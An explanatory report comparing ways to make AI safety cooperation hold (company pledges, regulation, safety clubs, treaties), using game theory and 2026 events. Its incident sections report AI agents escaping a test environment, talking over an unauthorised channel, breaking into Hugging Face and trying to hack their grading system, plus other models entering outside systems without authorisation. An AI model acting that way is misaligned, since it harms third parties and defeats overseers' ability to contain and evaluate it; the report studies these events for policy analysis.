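# Treaties, domestic regulation, safety clubs and agreements between AI companies: which can make cooperation on AI safety hold

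## Four ways to make AI developers cooperate

Cooperation on AI safety means that the companies and states building advanced AI accept common duties or limits, so that none of them falls behind by being careful. The companies are the few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far. There are four ways to arrange this cooperation. Companies can make an agreement among themselves. A government can regulate the developers within its reach. A limited group of states can form a club that follows common safety rules and reserves some benefit for its members. States can also conclude a treaty.

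These measures are needed because developers and their governments gain from speed, while the risks spread much more widely. A developer that releases a more capable model first wins customers, investment and staff, and its government expects economic and military strength to follow. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that harms from AI can cross borders and that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

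An incident in July 2026 showed the pattern on a small scale. A swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Hugging Face bore the consequences of OpenAI's decision to run the agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is the forecast of one executive, Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, though he adds that similar, milder incidents have happened at his own company.

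A developer that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage of doing so but removes only its own share of the danger, because its rivals carry on. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow unilaterally. The signatories, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools for slowing the whole field at once. The statement is good evidence of how people in the laboratories see the race, but because signing it took little sacrifice, it is only weak evidence of what their employers would give up to end it.

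A company cannot escape the problem by taking the lead, either. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more influence than a follower in moving its competitors towards better practice, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the field.

It is less clear that every actor would slow down if the others did. At a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Yet the Chinese newspaper Global Times had called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto notes. If an actor goes fast only because it fears falling behind, it needs assurance that its rivals will slow down too. Assurance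 alone won't slow an actor that wants speed for its own sake, which needs a reward or penalty large enough to change its mind.

### What cooperation can mean

Executives and officials use the word for at least four different things, which vary enormously in what they cost the parties.

Sharing safety information requires the least sacrifice of the four. Developers or governments tell one another about incidents, dangerous findings and safety techniques that work. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China expected to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Those who share give up some secrecy and may be embarrassed, but they remain free to build and sell whatever they like.

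Common testing standards require somewhat more of developers, who must run the same tests and interpret the results in the same way. This takes time and money, and it can produce results a company would rather not have. How much the standards improve safety depends on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score significantly. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. International standards would also require government institutes to trust one another's results, because each institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction.

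Developers can cooperate by holding back models that tests show to be dangerous. A developer whose model crosses an agreed danger line does not release it, or stops training it further, until the safeguards are good enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a legal version called release gate regulation, in which independent bodies test the model and a regulator then decides whether the developer may deploy it or must first add protections. The sacrifice is large and very uneven, because the developer with the dangerous model has to hold it back after paying to train it, while everyone else continues to sell.

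Pacing puts the heaviest burden on developers. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants the developers in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and in his November essay he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such limits would slow every developer all the time, even before any test had found a problem with a particular model. Each developer would also gain a great deal by cheating while the others complied.

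Holding back a model is easy to confuse with pacing, and public debate in September 2026 mixed up the two. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) presented leading figures in the industry as agreed that development needed to slow down, but their offers were narrower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he agreed with Amodei on pacing, but his concrete pledge was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which helps them check on a company but does not by itself slow it. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

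Musk's alternative would keep criminals from using a dangerous product. It would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because a model that the public cannot use can still write code for its developer and help build the next model.

### The four instruments and their legal form

A company agreement is a commitment without legal force that AI developers make to one another or in parallel. It can be a signed text or one company's public pledge that another company matches, as Altman matched Amodei's on evaluators. The usual argument for company agreements is that they are quick. In a passage in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time while AI advances very fast, so companies should set standards voluntarily alongside the work on legislation.

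Domestic regulation is the law of a single jurisdiction, which here means a country, a US state or the European Union. Belfield sorts the requirements that such laws place on frontier developers into four groups. Developers must notify the government before a very large training run, disclose how they protect their models from theft, report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and hand over the results of safety tests. Unlike an agreement between companies, the law binds companies that object to it and companies founded after it passed.

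A safety club is a limited group of states that follow common AI safety rules and reserve some benefit for members. In Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, the benefit is access to the most advanced AI chips, which states could import only if an international agency had certified their domestic rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related plan by the governance researcher Robert Trager and others, in which an international body certifies states and the certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

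A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. It can have two parties or nearly two hundred. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a framework convention is a treaty that sets out general obligations first and leaves the specifics to later protocols. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a framework convention, and it was the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

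| Instrument | Whom it binds | What gives it force | Who enforces it | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company agreement | The developers that join | Their word and their reputation | Nobody with power to compel; other signatories, staff and customers can react | It announces a new policy, or quietly stops complying |
| Domestic regulation | Every developer within the law's reach | Statute | Regulators and courts of that jurisdiction | It gives up the jurisdiction and its market, or gets the law changed |
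| Safety club | Member states, which apply the rules to their own companies | A benefit closed to outsiders, sometimes with a treaty beneath it | The other members, by withdrawing the benefit | It resigns and loses the benefit |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | International law | The parties themselves, sometimes through an international body | It gives notice under the withdrawal clause |

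The column on leaving matters because a promise means little if a party can easily abandon it. Treaties are easier to leave than their formality suggests. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the usual model in proposals for AI, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Domestic regulation binds companies tightly, but it does not bind the government that made it. A strict national law therefore gives rival countries little assurance, because the next legislature may repeal it and foreigners have no standing to object.

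Treaties and safety clubs bind states, but companies carry out most AI training runs. A treaty that limits AI development therefore constrains a developer only if the developer's government writes those limits into domestic law and enforces them.

Clubs and treaties can overlap, since a club may have a treaty as its founding document. Belfield himself calls the Secure Chips Agreement a Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips. An arrangement works as a club if its members would stay without the legal obligation, to keep their access to chips or a market. If they would have no reason to stay, the arrangement relies on its force as a treaty.

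### Borderline cases

Some real arrangements are hard to place in the table. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord counts as a company agreement despite the president's signature, because no law backs it and no regulator can punish a signatory for ignoring it.

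A declaration that governments adopt at a summit is soft law, which states an intention without creating a legal duty, so it is not a treaty. Having few signatories does not make it a safety club either. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains in November 2026 (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026), but it covers supply and infrastructure rather than common safety rules for AI models.

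A hotline between two states, such as the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, lets them share information but doesn't restrain any developer. It would become a treaty instrument only if the two governments put it into a binding text, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

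An export control takes the form of domestic regulation because it binds one country's exporters, but it targets foreigners who never agreed to it. On its own, it is closer to coercion than to cooperation. It becomes a way to enforce a club's safety rules when several states apply the same control and exempt one another on condition that each follows those rules.

The last case is a state law that binds companies worldwide because they sell in that state. It is also domestic regulation, but the size of the state's market extends its reach. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) classes this with export controls as a unilateral approach, and mentions the "Brussels Effect" and the "California Effect", in which one jurisdiction's rules spill over into others. How far they spill over depends on what the law regulates. A developer can comply with a rule about release by keeping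 a model out of one market, but a rule about training changes the model everywhere, unless the developer trains a separate one.

### Three questions

Any of the four instruments can in principle be used for any of the four kinds of cooperation. A treaty may only set up an exchange of information, and a handful of companies could try to agree on pacing. This makes the instruments' records hard to compare, because an agreement that requires almost nothing is easy to keep. A comparison also has to account for what researchers who study treaties call depth, which is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done anyway.

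The first question is which instrument is most likely to hold when its parties compete hard and the agreement requires them to change their behavior substantially. The second is what each instrument needs to work at all, such as a way to detect cheating, permission under competition law, a legislative majority or a benefit that outsiders want enough to join.

The third question is how the instruments combine, since the proposals use more than one. Belfield begins with domestic rules, adds an international agency to harmonise and monitor them, and then makes chip imports depend on compliance. Amodei starts with a pledge his company can make alone, moves on to coordination among developers in democratic countries, parts of which he says will need government support, and ends with an attempt to bring in authoritarian states, though he does not insist on that order. People who favour cooperation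 disagree about whether a weak early step makes the harder ones easier or gives governments and companies an excuse to put them off.

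## What makes an agreement hold when rivals compete

No higher authority enforces treaties or agreements between companies, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Similarly, a domestic safety law lasts only if the government finds it worth keeping while other countries race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when an agreement can last under these conditions.

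### The same race with one number changed

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to race. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the two games differ in only one number.

| One developer | Its rival | Its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Its payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Careful | 5 | 2 |
| Careful | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

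In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would still race to get the 5. Somebody has to make racing less rewarding than being careful, through a fine, the loss of a market or retaliation.

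The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, perhaps because even one developer racing could cause a disaster that harms it too. Each developer therefore does best by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. Cooperation can hold without the threat of punishment if each developer is assured that the other will be careful.

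Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) show in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how to calculate how much assurance a developer needs. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival being careful. In the stag hunt above, being careful is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so being careful is the better choice when p exceeds one half. In the dilemma, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), which is more than 3p for any p.

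They use this comparison to derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, the p in the calculation. The other four correspond to the rows of the table: a large gain when everybody cooperates, a small loss for a party whose cooperation goes unreturned, a small advantage from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a heavy loss when everybody defects (breaks the agreement). The factors affect one another. For example, if being careful alone brought −2 instead of 0, a developer in the stag hunt would need to be 75% sure that its rival would cooperate, rather than 50%.

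Askell and colleagues also observe that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would solve the stag hunt, but only some solutions to the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement with penalties is therefore safer than one that only provides assurance when nobody knows which game the developers are in, though penalties are harder to negotiate. They treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, but admit that real companies invest in safety by degrees and may neglect it without meaning to. If an agreement is vague, rivals may be unable to tell whether someone has broken it, and so won't know when to respond.

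### Which game describes AI

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. This is fairly weak evidence, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give that answer, since he gains most when rival companies slow down and his own does not.

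The game also depends on what the parties are trying to agree on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This classification is a design choice, not a measured result, but it seems right to apply it here. A company gains little from being the only one to ignore a good safety technique, whereas the only company to ignore a pacing agreement pulls ahead of its rivals.

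Whether an agreement holds also depends on how dangerous the parties think the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to pause only if the other does. If they consider it less bad still, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In a fourth outcome, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Assurance would not help in that case, because the laggard already knows that the leader has paused.

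The paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but that the room for one currently looks limited. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The result relevant here holds whether or not a moratorium is wise: two governments facing the same technology can be in different strategic games if one fears losing control of it and the other does not.

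Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division for companies. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among the strategies they focus on. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so two firms can remain stuck in a race even though each would earn more by pacing. The model counts only the firms' own losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to society.

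### Lasting cooperation in the repeated dilemma

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, parties can cooperate if they keep dealing with each other, because one that cheats can lose the benefits of cooperation later. For example, two AI developers might both be careful, each ready to race forever once it discovers that the other has raced. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

T is the payoff from racing while the rival is careful, R is the payoff when both are careful, and P is the payoff when both race. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth d now, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Detecting a cheater takes k rounds, and the cheater collects T in each.

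A developer that keeps the agreement for ever earns R in every round, which is worth:

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

A developer that cheats earns T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth:

T(1 − d^k) / (1 − d) + d^k P / (1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k P. Rearranged, the condition for lasting cooperation is:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

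The numerator is what a party gains by cheating in each round before it is caught, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other side retaliates. With the illustrative payoffs from the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. This means d must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one round, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. When detection is slower, the parties have to care much more about the future to resist the same temptation.

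The threat to end cooperation for good is believable in this game because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But a false alarm would also trigger it, so Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, which keeps an error or a misreading from starting a spiral of distrust. More forgiveness, however, also reduces the penalty for cheating.

### What breaks the result

The condition assumes that there is always a next round. In practice, d combines how much a party values the future with how likely it thinks another round is. The idealised AI race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has a 20% chance of ending after every round from the fifth onwards. If we use that chance in our own example, even a perfectly patient developer has a d of only 0.8. That is enough to sustain cooperation when the other side detects cheating after one round, but not when detection takes four.

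An agreement is much harder to sustain if the first company to build a certain system could permanently shut out its rivals, because they would have no later round in which to punish it for breaking the agreement. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game for this reason. They also give reasons to doubt that being first would be so decisive. The race may have no end point, and in many industries latecomers have done better than pioneers. But a large prize can still outweigh caution. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

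Slow detection does more damage in AI than the simple formula suggests. In the repeated dilemma, retaliation brings the cheat's payoff down to everyone else's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that races in secret builds a lead and keeps it even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is in the middle range and below a ceiling, pacing holds only if the delay before a rival's progress becomes visible is short enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an assessor with the kind of access Altman pledged, could shorten the delay.

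Cooperation is weaker when there are more developers. Cheaters are harder to identify, and retaliating by racing hurts the parties that kept their word. Each developer also bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

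Gan also calculates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and that a common limit on the share of computing power spent on research would stretch this to 69 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so they are not forecasts. A more useful finding is that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals only partly slow down. By the same logic, Gan argues that the audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 may improve safety, but that each lab still gains as much as before from going faster because the accord doesn't limit speed.

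The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that with few labs, each can identify possible partners and observe violations, although every deal still takes resources to set up and verify.

Members of an agreement cannot punish outsiders by withdrawing cooperation, because outsiders never took part in it. Outsiders can also make the agreement less valuable to its members. If an outsider takes customers from the two careful developers, so that R falls from 3 to 2 while T and P stay the same, the required d rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with detection after one round, and to about 0.93 with detection after four. If R fell to 1, the members would gain nothing from cooperating, and the agreement would not hold however patient they were.

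### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even if fast detection supports cooperation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found this in an early model on which much of the later work builds. In the model, several teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

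A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, is higher when skill counts for more relative to cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is higher.

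With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more. The model's formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows every team's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. With five teams, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases, so here the number of teams matters more than what they know.

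Armstrong and colleagues qualify the finding by noting that when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

The stronger reply is that their teams each choose once and never respond to one another, so a team can use information to decide when to gamble but not to punish a cheat. In *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms decide at every moment whether to stop for good, Fudenberg and Koh find that immediate observation limits how far the race goes, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and respond. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing.

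Whether an agreement holds also depends on what rivals learn about each other. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposes ways for a developer to check that its competitors follow good practice instead of cutting corners. These checks need not reveal who is ahead. Separating conduct from competitive position in this way could work quite well for testing standards or security rules. It is harder for agreements on pacing, because checking how fast a company is advancing reveals a good deal about how far it has got.

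More transparency isn't always better in the newer models either. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can make it attractive to wait for the other to stop first. Better monitoring can then destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it. An agreement that relies on partial monitoring could therefore fail to produce restraint.

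### Broad and shallow, or deep and narrow

The economist Scott Barrett studied a related problem in environmental treaties, where each country's effort benefits many countries. He found that self-enforcing treaties tend to be either broad and shallow, with many members that do little more than they would do anyway, or deep and narrow, with few members that do a lot.

To deter a country from leaving, the remaining members must threaten to reduce their own efforts and be willing to do so. In a large treaty that achieves a great deal, reducing their efforts would hurt them badly, so they would rather carry on without the country that left. Every member can foresee this, so many leave. A treaty can avoid the problem by staying small enough that each departure makes the others' efforts not worth continuing, or by asking for so little that few countries are tempted to leave.

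An example with ten identical countries shows why a treaty may keep only a few members. Each country can take a measure that costs it 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all ten take part, each ends up with 15. The measure is not worthwhile for two members alone, since 2 × 2 is less than 5, but it is for three. In a treaty of three, if any member leaves, the other two stop, so all three stay. In a treaty of four, a member that leaves gets 6 instead of 3, because the other three carry on. Members of larger treaties have the same incentive to leave, so membership shrinks to three.

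Now suppose the benefit is only 0.6. The measure then leaves its members better off only if at least nine take part, so nine join and stay. Participation is high, but there was little to gain, since full cooperation among all ten would have given each country only 1.

Barrett's trade-off between breadth and depth may matter less for AI in one respect. A handful of companies in a few countries do most frontier development, so a treaty with few members could cover most of the activity. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced developer. If that is close to the truth, a deep treaty that leaves out one capable state may achieve very little, whereas a climate treaty with a missing member still reduces emissions. The trade-off also depends on how members can punish a deserter. A penalty that does little harm to the members imposing it, such as the trade measures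 in William Nordhaus's proposal for climate clubs, could support a treaty that is both broader and deeper.

### Six criteria for judging the instruments

The models show which conditions help an agreement hold, and six criteria cover the main ones. The models don't predict whether a particular agreement will survive, because nobody can measure the payoffs with any confidence.

Participation is the share of relevant actors that the agreement binds. An actor is relevant if it trains frontier models or could soon start, so the number of signatories can be misleading. For example, one state with several frontier developers adds more to a pacing agreement than a hundred states with none.

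An agreement's depth is how much it changes its parties' behaviour. A record of compliance with a shallow agreement means little, because a company that promises to run tests it already runs will keep that promise under almost any arrangement.

Detection covers both whether the other parties would notice a violation and how soon. Speed matters at least as much as certainty, since a developer can keep the lead it builds before the violation is noticed. Rivals also need to learn of the violation, because a finding that stays with an evaluator or a regulator gives them no assurance.

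To deter violations, a punishment must make a violator that is caught lose more than it gained, and those responsible for imposing the punishment must be willing to do so. A punishment written into an agreement is hard to carry out if it would harm the punishers as much as the violator.

Speed of adoption is how soon an instrument can start to restrain the parties. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that is far enough ahead of safety research keeps racing, even though the same strategy would have led to pacing if safety research had been closer behind. By the time an instrument that takes five years to negotiate is ready, there may be no agreement the leader would keep.

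An agreement is durable if it survives a new government, a change of chief executive or a shift in who leads the AI race. Durability affects behaviour well before any of these happens, because a company that expects a rule to disappear after the next election has little future cooperation to lose and so more reason to cheat now.

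## Agreements between AI companies

AI companies have agreed to warn one another about dangers and to publish safety policies, but by early December 2026 no frontier developer had announced an agreement with a rival to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work during 2026, at some loss to themselves, and then asked the rest of the industry for common limits.

### Forms of agreement, from shallow to deep

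The shallowest form of agreement is information sharing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them and capabilities that worry them. A member gives up some secrecy but learns about attacks that may reach its own models next, so it has a reason to stay even if nobody punishes those who leave. Common technical standards require little more from members. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

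Companies give up more under parallel safety frameworks. Each company writes its own policy, which states what capabilities it would consider dangerous and what safeguards it must have before it trains or releases a model with them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. A company with such a policy gives up the freedom to release a model on schedule when its tests go badly. But the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy, so it largely decides how much it gives up.

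Some pledges depend on what rivals do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A promise of restraint that depends on rivals requires nothing of a company until they meet the condition. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, says Anthropic would never have to keep its earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because one of them would never slow down.

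A conditional promise to slow down can help if AI companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do. The promise gives rivals some assurance without committing the company that makes it to slow down alone. But someone must be able to tell when the condition has been met. Otherwise, two companies can keep racing while each waits for the other to slow down.

Joint pacing would be the deepest form of cooperation, because each company would give up progress it could make. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

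Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the test. A model that always gave the correct text a probability of 1 would score 0, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's measurements, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. The company expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, although Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation and not the proposed ceiling.

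A company could respect a limit on perplexity and still race to build more capable models. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so he wants to combine the measure with others. Developers also train and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in an essay on 30 November but did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

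Publishing perplexity scores also lets rivals see who is ahead. Pachocki accepts this drawback for the sake of shared standards. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew one another's capabilities often took more risks, so publishing the scores without agreeing on a limit could make the race more dangerous.

Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the limits. OpenAI had already called on frontier labs a year earlier to agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*.

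### Promises made and withdrawn

AI companies made their broadest set of promises in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would find intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

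On paper this was a promise to stop, made by a Chinese company alongside American ones, but each signatory chose its own threshold, and some took much longer than others to publish one. By the end of 2025, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

The commitments also had no procedure for deciding whether a company had broken them, and nobody had the authority to do so. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before it published a report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was keeping them.

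Anthropic had made the most explicit promise to stop. Its 2023 framework committed it to pause training if its safeguards were not adequate for the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise in version 3.0 of the policy with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others continued at full speed.

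Kaplan's reason is sound in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, because in either game a developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The withdrawal therefore shows that Anthropic had little confidence in its rivals' restraint. We can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if it had been confident.

Some supporters of safety frameworks never expected companies to keep them in all circumstances. They hoped that once most developers had voluntarily adopted a precaution, legislators could more easily require it. On this view, removing the promise does less damage, though it leaves legislators with a weaker industry practice to build on.

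### The Hugging Face incident and the call for pacing

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the danger of racing much more concrete. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment. Exame, citing METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. Amodei adds that the agents tried to hack the system grading their performance.

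The attack was also hard to treat as one company's mistake. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation during tests, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own.

Employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* the same month. On 6 September, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards.

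Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. He was worried about the attack, and also that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because models increasingly helped build their successors. In 2023, he had seen little sense in a slowdown, because learning about alignment from the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

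His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, then common standards and limits for developers in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that evaluators let others watch the company without slowing it, while every step that would slow it depends on somebody else. The second step may even need an exemption from US competition law. The objection is accurate, but evaluators could still matter for a later agreement, because rivals will not accept a limit on speed if they cannot find out who has broken it.

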